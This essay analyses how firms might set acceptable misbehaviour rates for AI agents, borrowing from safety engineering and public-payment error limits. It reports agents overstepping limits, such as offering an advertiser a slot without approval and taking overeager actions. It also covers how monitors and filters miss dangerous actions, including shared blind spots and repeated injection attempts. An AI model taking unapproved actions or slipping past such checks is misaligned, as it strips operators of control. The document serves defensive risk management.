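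Lenskjold and colleagues also suggest that staff distrust errors they can't explain. An explanation helps a manager judge whether an error will recur and how to prevent it. But people's decisions can be hard to explain too, and even experts reach different conclusions from the same knee X-ray. An agent can leave a complete log of its commands, and often written reasoning, which is more than most clerks leave. That reasoning may be misleading, though, and Anthropic changed its diagnosis of its own incidents despite having full transcripts. This argument for being stricter with agents is strongest where a firm's records are too poor to reconstruct what its agent did.

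People mark an AI system down even for errors they can understand. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes experiments in which participants rated an AI system that looks for people in images. They gave it about 95 when it found everyone and about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible.

The Copenhagen team's third suggestion was that colleagues forgive each other but not software, which they called "the asocial guy in the room". Older experiments conflict on this. Besanson and Todeschini cite a 2015 study in which people who saw an algorithm make small errors abandoned it for worse human forecasters, and a 2019 study in which people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

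Recent evidence suggests that users are fairly forgiving. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool after it had made one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids were less than a quarter lower after five errors than after one, though the first error might have lowered bids more than the later ones. A woman interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) had to make a presentation herself after a chatbot said it would do it and failed. She kept using the chatbot because it had helped her in more important ways, including in leaving a religious cult. The kind of error also matters. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) were more willing to reuse a chatbot after a factual mistake than after a biased answer or a hallucination.

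Even if people did forgive machines less, that wouldn't necessarily justify a lower limit. A wrong refund costs the same whoever issued it. If a machine's mistake drives away customers who would have stayed after a clerk's, the firm should count that loss, but otherwise customers' irritation has little to do with how much harm the agent does. People also forgive colleagues partly because colleagues learn. A fixed algorithm doesn't learn, but an agent may improve when its supplier releases a new model. The new model may also behave unexpectedly, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did, so the agent's earlier record is only a partial guide.

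Accountability seems to me a better argument than forgiveness for tolerating fewer errors from agents than from people, because it concerns who faces the consequences. A careless clerk risks a warning or dismissal, whereas an agent risks nothing and someone else must answer for its errors. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, 47% of professionals said that final responsibility for errors in AI-assisted work lies with the individual professional. A lawyer who must answer for mistakes made by someone else's software can reasonably want fewer of them.

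However, a strict standard can harm the patients it is meant to protect by keeping a worse process in place. Suppose an AI system catches 90 of 100 chest-pain emergencies and refers 50 of 100 patients who don't need a referral. The system fails the standard of both Swedish groups. If the hospital therefore keeps the nurse, it misses 16 emergencies instead of ten and makes 66 needless referrals instead of 50.

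A defender of the stricter standard could reply that the 90 comes from a test, and that systems often do worse in use. Many of the firms VentureBeat surveyed had released agents that passed internal tests and then failed customers. It is reasonable to require a margin over the human baseline for this reason, but the margin should shrink as evidence from real use accumulates. If a hospital still demands 95 after the system has caught 90 in every 100 for two years, uncertainty about how the system performs in use no longer explains the demand.

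Even the human baseline is sometimes too strict. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that a modestly accurate system can still save resources and give more people access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether AI should have lower acceptable error rates than humans, and answer "Not necessarily", provided that it maintains reasonable standards and helps short-staffed departments. When the alternative to an agent is a long queue, the fair comparison is between the harm the agent causes and the harm people suffer while they wait.

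### Error rates that governments already accept

Organisations have long stated how much error they will accept from people, particularly when they hand out public money. In the United States, state agencies decide who qualifies for federal disability benefits, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) sets the accuracy they must meet. SSA's *Performance accuracy standard* gives a target of 97% and a threshold of 90.6% for the share of cases that reviewers don't have to send back for correction or more evidence. A missing medical record counts as an error even if the decision was right, so the 97% target corresponds to 99% correct decisions. SSA's *Standards of performance* describes the threshold as the "minimum acceptable level", and an agency that falls below it can lose some or all of the work.

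This arrangement would suit agents quite well. It has a target, a lower threshold that triggers action, and a consequence that everyone knows beforehand. A firm could use a strict standard as its target and the human baseline as its threshold. It could then adopt a system that is already better than its staff while still aiming for a better one.

Comparing an agent with such a standard requires converting between errors per case and errors per action. If a case took 100 independent actions, an accuracy of 90.6% per case would mean about one error per 1,000 actions. The agents in the earlier example, which take one dangerous action in 10,000, get just under 1% of tasks wrong and would comfortably meet even the 97% target. Five dangerous actions a month may still be too many, because an office can usually complete a file with a missing record but may not be able to recover a deleted database.

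Congress has set a general limit of 10% on the rate of improper payments in federal spending. These are payments that an agency should not have made or that were for the wrong amount, including underpayments. Under *Title 31—Money and Finance* of the U.S. Code, an agency complies with the law only if it reports a rate below 10% for every programme that has to publish an estimate.

Agencies still exceed the 10% limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* (2026), 19 programmes did so in the 2025 fiscal year. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, has reported an error rate of at least 23% every year for 21 years. The government has kept the programme running, presumably because Congress thinks the support is worth the errors, so the rate it tolerates in practice is at least 23%.

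Food aid has a tighter limit and a financial penalty. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national error rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62%, against a threshold of 6%. States at or above 6% will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the benefits themselves, in most cases from October 2027. But according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026), states with a rate of at least 13.34% in 2026 could have the penalty delayed until the 2030 fiscal year. A state just under that rate could therefore pay years before a state just over it, which is a poor incentive for states near 13.34%.

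None of these figures measures only human error. OPB reports that state agencies attribute food-aid mistakes about equally to recipients and administrators. Federal totals also include payments that lack the documents needed to judge them. A firm therefore shouldn't copy 10% or 6% into its policy on agents. The figures are useful as a precedent because they show that a legislature can publish a tolerance well above zero for errors that affect people's income.

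### Where the comparison misleads

Many organisations don't know their human error rate. The Congressional Research Service found that the Department of Defense had not reported valid estimates of improper payments for 15 consecutive years. If a department legally required to measure its errors can't do so, an ordinary company probably doesn't know how often its staff email the wrong client. It may not look for the human rate until it starts measuring the agent, and by then the people may have moved to other work.

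A human baseline measured on one task or in one setting may not apply to another. Lenskjold and colleagues cite human error rates of 3–6% for X-rays in general, far below the 10–14% for grading knees. In *CoworkerBench*, professionals working without AI met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed 6.2% of their workdays. But they were new to the simulated company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed, so Barres and colleagues treat these scores as a lower bound on human performance. An agent that exceeds these scores may still do worse than an employee who has done the job for five years.

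People's work usually goes through checks too, so a fair comparison uses the rates at which problems get past the checks in each case. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each scan, and a trial with 55,581 women tested replacing one of them with AI. As Viberg Johansson and colleagues recount, one radiologist with AI found more cancers than two radiologists and called back fewer women. The clinic needed a comparison with two radiologists because it never relied on one alone.

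An agent can also match or beat people on average while making a different mix of errors. Barres and colleagues graded agents and professionals on the same checks in 27 tasks. The average agent led by 26 percentage points on technical checks, which it could pass by working alone with what it had been given, and by 21 points on most checks that depended on its relationships with colleagues. On discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, it led by one point, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The best agent led in every category. A manager who looked only at the overall score would expect the average agent to be much more discreet than it was.

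The remaining failures are often misbehaviour in the sense used here. One task was to run a television schedule, and in two of three runs Astra 6.2 offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. When models reasoned for longer, they omitted required actions 30% less often but took forbidden actions only 10% less often. An upgrade could therefore improve average performance while making forbidden actions a larger share of the remaining failures.

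A simpler problem is that an agent may handle far more requests than people did. Suppose clerks handle 500 requests a month and get 2% wrong, which makes ten mistakes. An agent that handles 50,000 and gets 1% wrong makes 500 mistakes, fifty times as many at half the error rate. If most of those requests would otherwise have gone unanswered, the agent may still be worth using, but the staff who correct mistakes will have fifty times as much to do. Reported improper federal payments grew in this way, from $46 billion in 2004 to $186 billion in 2025, partly because spending increased while many programmes' error rates hardly improved.

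American law deals with this by using both the rate and the total. A programme counts as at risk of significant improper payments if those payments may exceed both $10 million and 1.5% of its spending, or if they may exceed $100 million whatever the percentage. In a programme that spends $100 billion, the second test applies once the rate exceeds 0.1%. A firm could likewise require its agent to match the clerks' 2% error rate and also make no more than 50 mistakes a month. At 50,000 requests a month, the second requirement would limit the agent's error rate to 0.1%, a twentieth of the clerks' rate.

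## How safety engineering sets limits on risk

A firm that uses a human baseline can compare its agent with its staff, but it can't tell whether the staff were safe enough. Engineers in dangerous industries usually decide instead how often a particular accident may happen, then work backwards to how reliable each part of the system has to be. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, note that people could not have done the work of a nuclear power station, so there was no human error rate to copy.

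### Three regions of risk

The best-known British scheme appears in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the regulator's approach from nuclear power to workplace risks in general. HSE sorts risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk in principle rules out the activity, however useful it is, unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that people ignore similar ones in daily life, and the regulator does not usually ask for further precautions.

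Tolerable risks fall between unacceptable risks and broadly acceptable ones. People live with them for the sake of a benefit, and whoever creates such a risk must keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

For the risk of death, HSE draws the boundaries at these yearly chances for any one person:

| Boundary | Who is at risk | Chance of death in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | Workers | 1 in 1,000 |
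| Unacceptable above | Members of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | Both | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A risk of one in a million is tiny compared with the background risk of death, which HSE puts at about one in a hundred a year, averaged over a lifetime.

A limit on one person's risk takes no account of how many people might die together, so there is a separate limit for large accidents. If an accident at a major industrial site could kill 50 or more people, HSE regards a frequency above once in 5,000 years as intolerable. Suppose 1,200 people live beside a chemical plant, and about once in 2,000 years an explosion would kill 60 of them. Each resident's yearly risk is

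1/2,000 × 60/1,200 = 1/40,000

This is well within the public's limit of 1 in 10,000. But the plant still fails the limit for large accidents, because the explosion is two and a half times as likely as that limit allows.

That second limit has a rather narrow basis. It comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

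The numbers also matter less in practice than their fame suggests. HSE first expects every firm to follow recognised good practice, regardless of its risk estimates. If good practice is to guard a machine's moving parts, the firm must fit the guard even if people use the machine only briefly. HSE also admits that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risk well below them. In 1999/2000 a British construction worker's chance of dying at work was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

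Public concern can also matter more than the average risk. The yearly risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

A firm that treated its agents this way would install basic controls before debating whether one dangerous action in 10,000 is too many. Many firms have not yet installed such controls. In the Token Security survey, almost a quarter of respondents said their organisations merely log an agent's out-of-scope actions.

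### As low as reasonably practicable

A firm whose risk is in the tolerable region can't stop at showing that it is below the upper limit. It has to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, describes how to make the comparison. The firm estimates the harm that a precaution would prevent and what it would cost in money, time and trouble, less any savings such as reduced damage to equipment. The inspector then looks at how far the cost exceeds the benefit:

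disproportion factor = cost per death prevented / value of preventing a death

HSE values preventing a death at about £1 million for this purpose. Suppose a new alarm system would cost £3 million over its life and prevent an expected half a death. It would cost £6 million per death prevented, which is six times HSE's value, so the factor is six. In ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the firm would refuse any measure with a factor above one. Under HSE's guidance, a factor of one or two might justify refusal when the risk is already close to broadly acceptable, but the factor has to be at least ten when the risk is close to unacceptable. The firm would therefore have to buy the alarm if its risk were close to unacceptable, and could probably refuse if its risk were close to broadly acceptable.

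HSE says that estimates of accident frequency can be ten or more times too high or too low, so the alarm's true factor might be 0.6 or 60. Inspectors make many of these decisions by professional judgement, supported by a rough calculation at most. Where uncertainty is large or the worst case is very bad, they expect the firm to adopt any precaution that seems reasonable at first sight.

Two questions from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, capture the idea: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" A firm asking them about an agent might notice that it could require approval before the agent emails people outside the company. If the only reason it hasn't is that nobody got round to it, the risk is not ALARP, even if the agent has never sent a bad email.

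This makes ALARP more demanding than a fixed limit for a firm that could easily improve. It can also be more lenient, because a precaution that a new plant must have may be too expensive to add to an old one. Firms whose old software can't properly restrict an agent's permissions are in a similar position, though they can usually keep the agent away from that software.

### Railways, control systems and aircraft

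The railway rule GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe as the old one. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the comparison in European transport regulation is with the existing state of the art. The word "overall" allows trade-offs. An agent that sends more emails to the wrong person but loses fewer files might pass, if somebody can say how many misdirected emails are as bad as one lost file.

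GAMAB depends heavily on which existing system is used for comparison. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers variously compare a new model with people, with their own previous model or with competitors' models. They warn that risk can gradually increase as these baselines move. For example, if a firm accepts new models that are each 20% riskier than the last, five upgrades will multiply the risk by about 2.5. GAMAB would forbid each of those upgrades, but only if the firm can measure a 20% difference in risk.

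Minimum endogenous mortality, another railway rule, uses a slowly changing death rate as its baseline. The European railway standard EN 50126 took the background death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the lowest of any age group, as about 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system should not noticeably raise that rate, so the standard limited the added risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year for each person, a twentieth of the background rate. The rule is hard to apply to office agents, because few of them threaten anyone's life and harms such as deleted databases have no equally natural background rate.

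For electronic safety equipment, engineers use the international standard IEC 61508. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, explains the method, which begins with how often an accident would happen if the equipment weren't there. If pressure in a vessel would cause an accident once in ten years, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years, an automatic shut-off may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed:

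allowed chance of failure = tolerable frequency / frequency without protection

The standard groups the answers into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

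The shut-off needs SIL 2. Qualifying takes more than a low failure rate in tests, because each level also has recommended methods for preventing design faults. The table applies to equipment that has to act no more than about once a year. For equipment that has to act more often, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

IEC 61508 also limits how reliable an engineer may claim the control system that runs the plant from day to day is. Unless the system's designers followed the standard, nobody may assume that its dangerous failures happen less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Brown says that this stops engineers from exaggerating the control system's reliability to save money on safety equipment. A firm that owns an agent has the same temptation, because the more it trusts the agent, the less it has to spend on checks.

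*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 limit of one in a billion flight hours for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so an aircraft with a hundred possible catastrophic failures could meet the limit for each one and still have a combined rate of one in ten million hours.

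### Working backwards from one serious event

An organisation can do the same calculation for an agent. Suppose a firm decides to tolerate one serious event in ten years, or 0.1 a year. Its agent takes a million actions a year. A filter examines every action but misses 10% of the dangerous ones, and half of those it misses cause serious harm. These figures are invented. If p is the chance that the agent attempts something dangerous in any one action, then

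1,000,000 × p × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1

p = 0.1 / 50,000 = 1/500,000

The agent may attempt a dangerous action at most once in 500,000 actions, or twice a year.

Replacing the filter with a person might not change the answer. In its guidance on control systems, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to respond correctly one time in ten. It allows one in a hundred only where the firm has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

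Campos and colleagues describe the same relationship for AI developers. The tolerable risk, the danger from the model and the strength of the safeguards are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. An adopter usually can't change how often a bought-in model attempts dangerous things, so it has to work out how strong the safeguards must be to keep the risk tolerable.

Take the organisation from the earlier example, whose agents take 600,000 actions a year, of which 60 are dangerous and get past every check. If half of those cause serious harm, it has 30 serious events a year. To reach 0.1 a year it needs an additional check that misses no more than

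0.1 / 30 = 1/300

of the dangerous actions that reach it. This is roughly the performance of SIL 2, although a check that has to act 60 times a year is too busy for the table. If each new filter misses 10% and the filters fail independently, two of them would miss 1 in 100 and three would miss 1 in 1,000, so the organisation needs three.

It may need more if things could go badly wrong in other ways. Engineers who assess one type of accident at a time commonly make its limit ten times stricter to leave room for the others, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018). In the first example, that would reduce the agent's allowance from one dangerous attempt in 500,000 actions to one in five million.

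### When the agent and the check share blind spots

This multiplication assumes that the filter catches this agent's dangerous actions as reliably as it caught the ones in its test. There is good reason to doubt this. An agent often does something dangerous because it has misread the situation and thinks the action is fine. If the filter is a similar model reading the same information, it may well make the same mistake.

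Suppose the filter shares half of the agent's misjudgements and always lets those actions through. It still misses 10% of the rest. Its real miss rate is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

With two dangerous attempts a year, half of them harmful if missed, the firm can expect 0.55 serious events a year, or about one every 22 months instead of one every ten years. To return to one every ten years, no more than one in 2.75 million of the agent's actions could be a dangerous attempt. If the filter shared all of the agent's misjudgements, it would catch none of the dangerous attempts, and the firm could expect one serious event a year.

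Adding more filters does not help much if they all have the same weakness. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 1%. But if a shared weakness means that each filter's 10% includes the same 5% of actions, and their other misses are independent, they would together miss about 5.3%. A third filter with the same weakness would only reduce this to about 5.0%, and adding more could not bring it below 5%.

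The overlap in these examples is invented, but the problem occurs in practice. In *CoworkerBench*, most of the models used as judges missed more than half of the failed runs. False information can also mislead both an agent and its check. Anthropic's models were falsely told that they had no internet access, and a filter told the same thing might well have approved their attacks as part of a simulation.

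Where several electronic systems protect against the same danger, HSE tells firms to make them sufficiently different in technology, construction, manufacturer or software. It also tells firms to account for anything the systems share, such as a power supply or a maintenance team, and prefers simple devices to complex ones. For an agent, this favours fixed permissions over a second model that checks the first. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete the customer database, the agent can't delete it even if both models judge the deletion reasonable. But fixed permissions can't catch a badly worded email to a client, so a firm will often need a model or a person to check what permissions can't. The firm should at least test that check on dangerous actions its own agent has attempted.

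### What transfers to agents

A shut-off valve wears out slowly, and engineers know roughly how its failure rate changes with age. An agent's failure rate can change suddenly when its supplier releases a new model or its owner connects another tool. The rate also depends on the work, so it would be unsafe to use either Anthropic's very low rate across many kinds of transcript or AISI's much higher rate in one exercise in the formula for an agent that answers customers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are hopeful about borrowing from safety engineering but expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as advanced AI.

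Attackers make the formula fail in another way. A valve's chance of failure doesn't rise because somebody wants it to fail. If a filter misses 10% of malicious instructions and an attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 - 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Once an attack gets past the filter, the attacker can send it again and again. The miss rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor estimate of how often the filter will miss attacks on an agent that reads email from strangers. The firm can limit how many attempts an outsider gets, or assume that the filter will eventually fail and restrict what a hijacked agent could do.

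HSE's best-known numbers are also about death, while most agents do other kinds of damage. But regulators already limit harms that they can't express as a yearly chance of death. For example, HSE described two kinds of limit on breathing in hazardous chemicals at work. Where a substance seemed to have a safe level, the limit was set where current science indicated minimal risk to health. Where no safe level could be identified and the effects were serious, the limit was what firms could reasonably achieve in the work where exposure was hardest to control, and they had to go lower still if they could.

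A firm could likewise set one limit for leaks of customer data and another for payments to the wrong account. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that developers and governments should also define intolerable levels of discrimination, economic disruption and other social harms. Adding these harms together is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues point out that financial loss and a violation of someone's rights have no obvious common scale, and that it isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

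Agents also lack the long, stable record that engineers have for valves. A firm that tolerates one serious event in ten years can't wait ten years to see whether it was right, and the model will have changed many times by then. It is also hard to show by testing that a rate is very low. Experts can estimate a rate without a record, but Raman and colleagues warn that for rare or novel catastrophes the estimated range may be too broad to give a clear limit.

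The usual remedy is a safety margin. If the firm in the first example thinks its estimate of dangerous attempts could be ten times too low, it can set a limit of one dangerous attempt in five million actions instead of one in 500,000. The tenfold allowance for other kinds of event lowers the limit to one in 50 million. At a million actions a year, that is one dangerous attempt in 50 years, which the firm could not realistically confirm. It would then do better to reduce the harm that a dangerous action can cause.

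An organisation can ban something without knowing its failure rate. Britain prohibited the manufacture and use of the chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it causes cancer and exposure to it is very hard to control. Similarly, a firm that can't estimate how often its agent would misuse the power to move money abroad can withhold that power. Bans, HSE's insistence on good practice and its question about what more one could do are probably the parts of safety engineering that apply best to AI agents, since none of them requires an accurate probability.

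### Tolerances in AI developers' frameworks

An adopter probably can't rely on its supplier to have defined a risk tolerance. Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) rated twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. Meta scored 22% on defining a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and the others below 10%.

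None of the twelve developers specified both a level of harm and the probability at which it would become unacceptable. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm would be too high. xAI specified a level of harm for certain kinds of misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but did not set a tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk of misaligned models, saying its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory. No developer set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them.

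These scores depend partly on who did the scoring. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which also produced the scheme behind the criteria and helped to write the framework of one of the twelve companies, G42. They rated published commitments, so a developer with strict private limits would have scored badly. Still, readers can check for themselves whether a document contains a probability, and outsiders can't use an unpublished limit.

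Ziosi and colleagues found much the same in April 2026. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack. Capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who uses the model, what they want and what obstacles they face. The thresholds therefore give an adopter little to use in its own calculation. The frameworks are also about catastrophes, and most define harm as something far more severe than an agent wiping a company's customer records.

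Developers may also have a legal reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues note that a Californian law, SB 53, allows a large developer to be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A missed numerical target would be much easier to prove than a failure to act "as appropriate".

Campos and colleagues think that regulators should ultimately set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until then, they want developers to state their own. Their example is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That seems alarmingly high, but a reader can object to a number more easily than to a phrase like "severe risk".

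### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a legal test for residual risk but no numerical limit. Article 9 covers systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Their providers must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". They must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks they can't remove and give users the information they need.

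Like ALARP, the Act expects continued effort, but it does not define "acceptable" by a probability or a factor of gross disproportion, so a provider has to judge what is acceptable and be ready to defend that judgement. Many office agents are outside the high-risk categories, and a firm that only uses a system has different duties from the company that provides it. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Providers of such systems should check which date now applies.

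Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations, which they can meet by following an EU code of practice. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the code requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that understate what a model can do, improvements after the assessment, and people getting round safeguards. They found that developers' frameworks often omit such margins. An adopter could sensibly allow for the same three things in its own margin, since its agent may also behave better in tests than at work.

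### Misapplied and borrowed numbers

Even in the chemical industry, where engineers have used numerical targets for decades, people often get them wrong. Stanley and colleagues, consultants who carry out such assessments, describe sites with similar hazards whose targets differ by orders of magnitude for no clear reason. HSE's boundaries are not in legislation, and each company chooses its own targets. Some engineers confuse the risk to one person with the risk to a group. Others apply a limit meant for all the dangers on a site to a single accident, which could allow ten times too much risk if there are ten such accidents.

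The consultants have seen mistakes that led firms to specify expensive SIL 3 equipment for minor hazards, and assessments in which several errors happened to cancel out. Their own paper mistakenly gives the target for a single death at a new site as 1 in 10,000 a year both before and after a tenfold reduction, though the accompanying table correctly gives the reduced target as 1 in 100,000. Since even specialists make such mistakes, a firm new to the method should have somebody check its arithmetic.

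Khlaaf and Myers West make the more basic complaint that AI companies borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering while replacing its methods with weaker ones, which they call "safety revisionism". In safety engineering, for example, a safety case is a structured argument that a system meets a limit already set for a particular use. In their view, developers have used the term for arguments with no such limit, creating a "veneer of safety" that could mislead the officials who approve a system. They also reject average human performance as a limit, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

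They write about military and other safety-critical AI, where the argument about human performance is stronger than it is for refunds, because a mistaken refund usually costs the same whoever makes it. Their point about borrowed language applies more widely. A supplier that calls its filter "SIL 2" because it missed 0.5% of a test set has taken the number from IEC 61508 but ignored the design and independence requirements that make the number believable.

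Khlaaf and Myers West also object to technologists deciding how much risk other people should bear. They argue that engineers should estimate the risk and democratic institutions should decide whether to accept it. A firm can reasonably decide for itself how many invoices an agent may misfile, but it has a much weaker claim to decide alone when the agent can harm people outside the firm who gain nothing from its use.

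Feakins and colleagues share some of these worries. They warn of "paper safety", in which a firm writes its safety argument to justify a decision it has already made. They recommend drawing more on safety engineering. They want developers to look for hazards from the start of a system's life until its retirement, keep a log of them, and name an owner for each remaining risk who decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. They also see promise in an equivalent of integrity levels for AI, though they acknowledge that engineers have had reservations about the original levels for years.

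An adopter can do a modest version of this on one page. Stanley and colleagues recommend that every assessment state which criteria it uses and where they came from. For the agent in the example, the adopter would record who chose the limit of one serious event in ten years and why, what counts as serious, and which test produced the 10% miss rate. The adopter would also record who accepted the remaining risk, and that the calculation expires when the supplier changes the model.

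## Weighing expected losses against the cost of prevention

A firm that can't say what rate of misbehaviour would be safe enough can still ask what rate would be cheapest. It estimates what misbehaviour costs, then keeps buying prevention for as long as the next measure saves more than it costs. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected loss = rate × exposure × average loss

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, one in 2,000 of them is dangerous and the average loss is $2,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a month. A filter that stops half of the dangerous actions saves $5,000. A second filter that stops half of the rest saves $2,500, so the firm should buy it for $1,000 but not for $3,000. (HSE's test of gross disproportion is stricter, and might require the firm to buy it even at $3,000.)

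The rate of incidents per use, the total number of incidents and their severity can move in different directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that incidents involving the most advanced AI systems roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of those systems grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years, but the number of incidents roughly quadrupled. The worst incidents also became more serious, from an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Trout and colleagues warn that their data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

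The same reasoning applies to a single action. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm should intervene exactly when the expected loss it avoids is at least as large as the added cost. If a check takes $3 worth of a person's time and catches 95% of dangerous actions, checking an action with a one in 2,000 chance of being dangerous is worthwhile only if the damage would average more than about $6,300. For an action with a one in 20 chance, the figure is about $63. A firm should therefore use its reviewers' time on the riskiest actions, if it can tell which those are.

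Catching errors costs less with some agents than with others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second system's mistakes were easier to identify. A firm choosing between them on accuracy alone would miss a large difference in cost.

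Errors can also build on each other when nobody checks the earlier steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a simple model. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the extent to which earlier unreviewed actions make that harm worse. Then

cost per action = (1 - a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

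Suppose an unreviewed action has an expected harm of h before errors build on each other, a review costs c, and β measures how strongly errors build. When h is less than c, the combined cost of harm and review is lowest if the firm leaves a share a = (c - h) / (2βh) of actions unreviewed, or all of them if the formula gives more than one. With β at 1.5 and a review cost of $10, the firm should leave 78% of actions unreviewed if the expected harm is $3, but only 8% if it is $8. If the expected harm is above $10, it should review everything. If errors didn't build on each other, the firm would review nothing at either $3 or $8.

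The model assumes that reviewers catch every dangerous action, which overstates the value of review. It also understates that value by treating all actions as equally risky, because a firm that reviews the riskiest actions prevents more loss for the same money.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

An automated check's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Making a check stricter lowers its miss rate but usually raises its false-block rate, as with the chest-pain referrals in the Swedish survey.

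In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an automated check for its coding agent. The agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without passing the check. For most other actions, a second model reviews the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the action again and reasons before deciding.

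| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. It also tested 1,000 invented data leaks and 52 real overeager actions. The 17% figure for overeager actions is rough because that sample is so small.

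Since the second stage only reviews flagged actions, it can withdraw a false alarm but can't catch anything the first stage missed. Judging by the figures, it withdrew about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct ones. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month, the second stage would reduce false blocks from about 850 to 40.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

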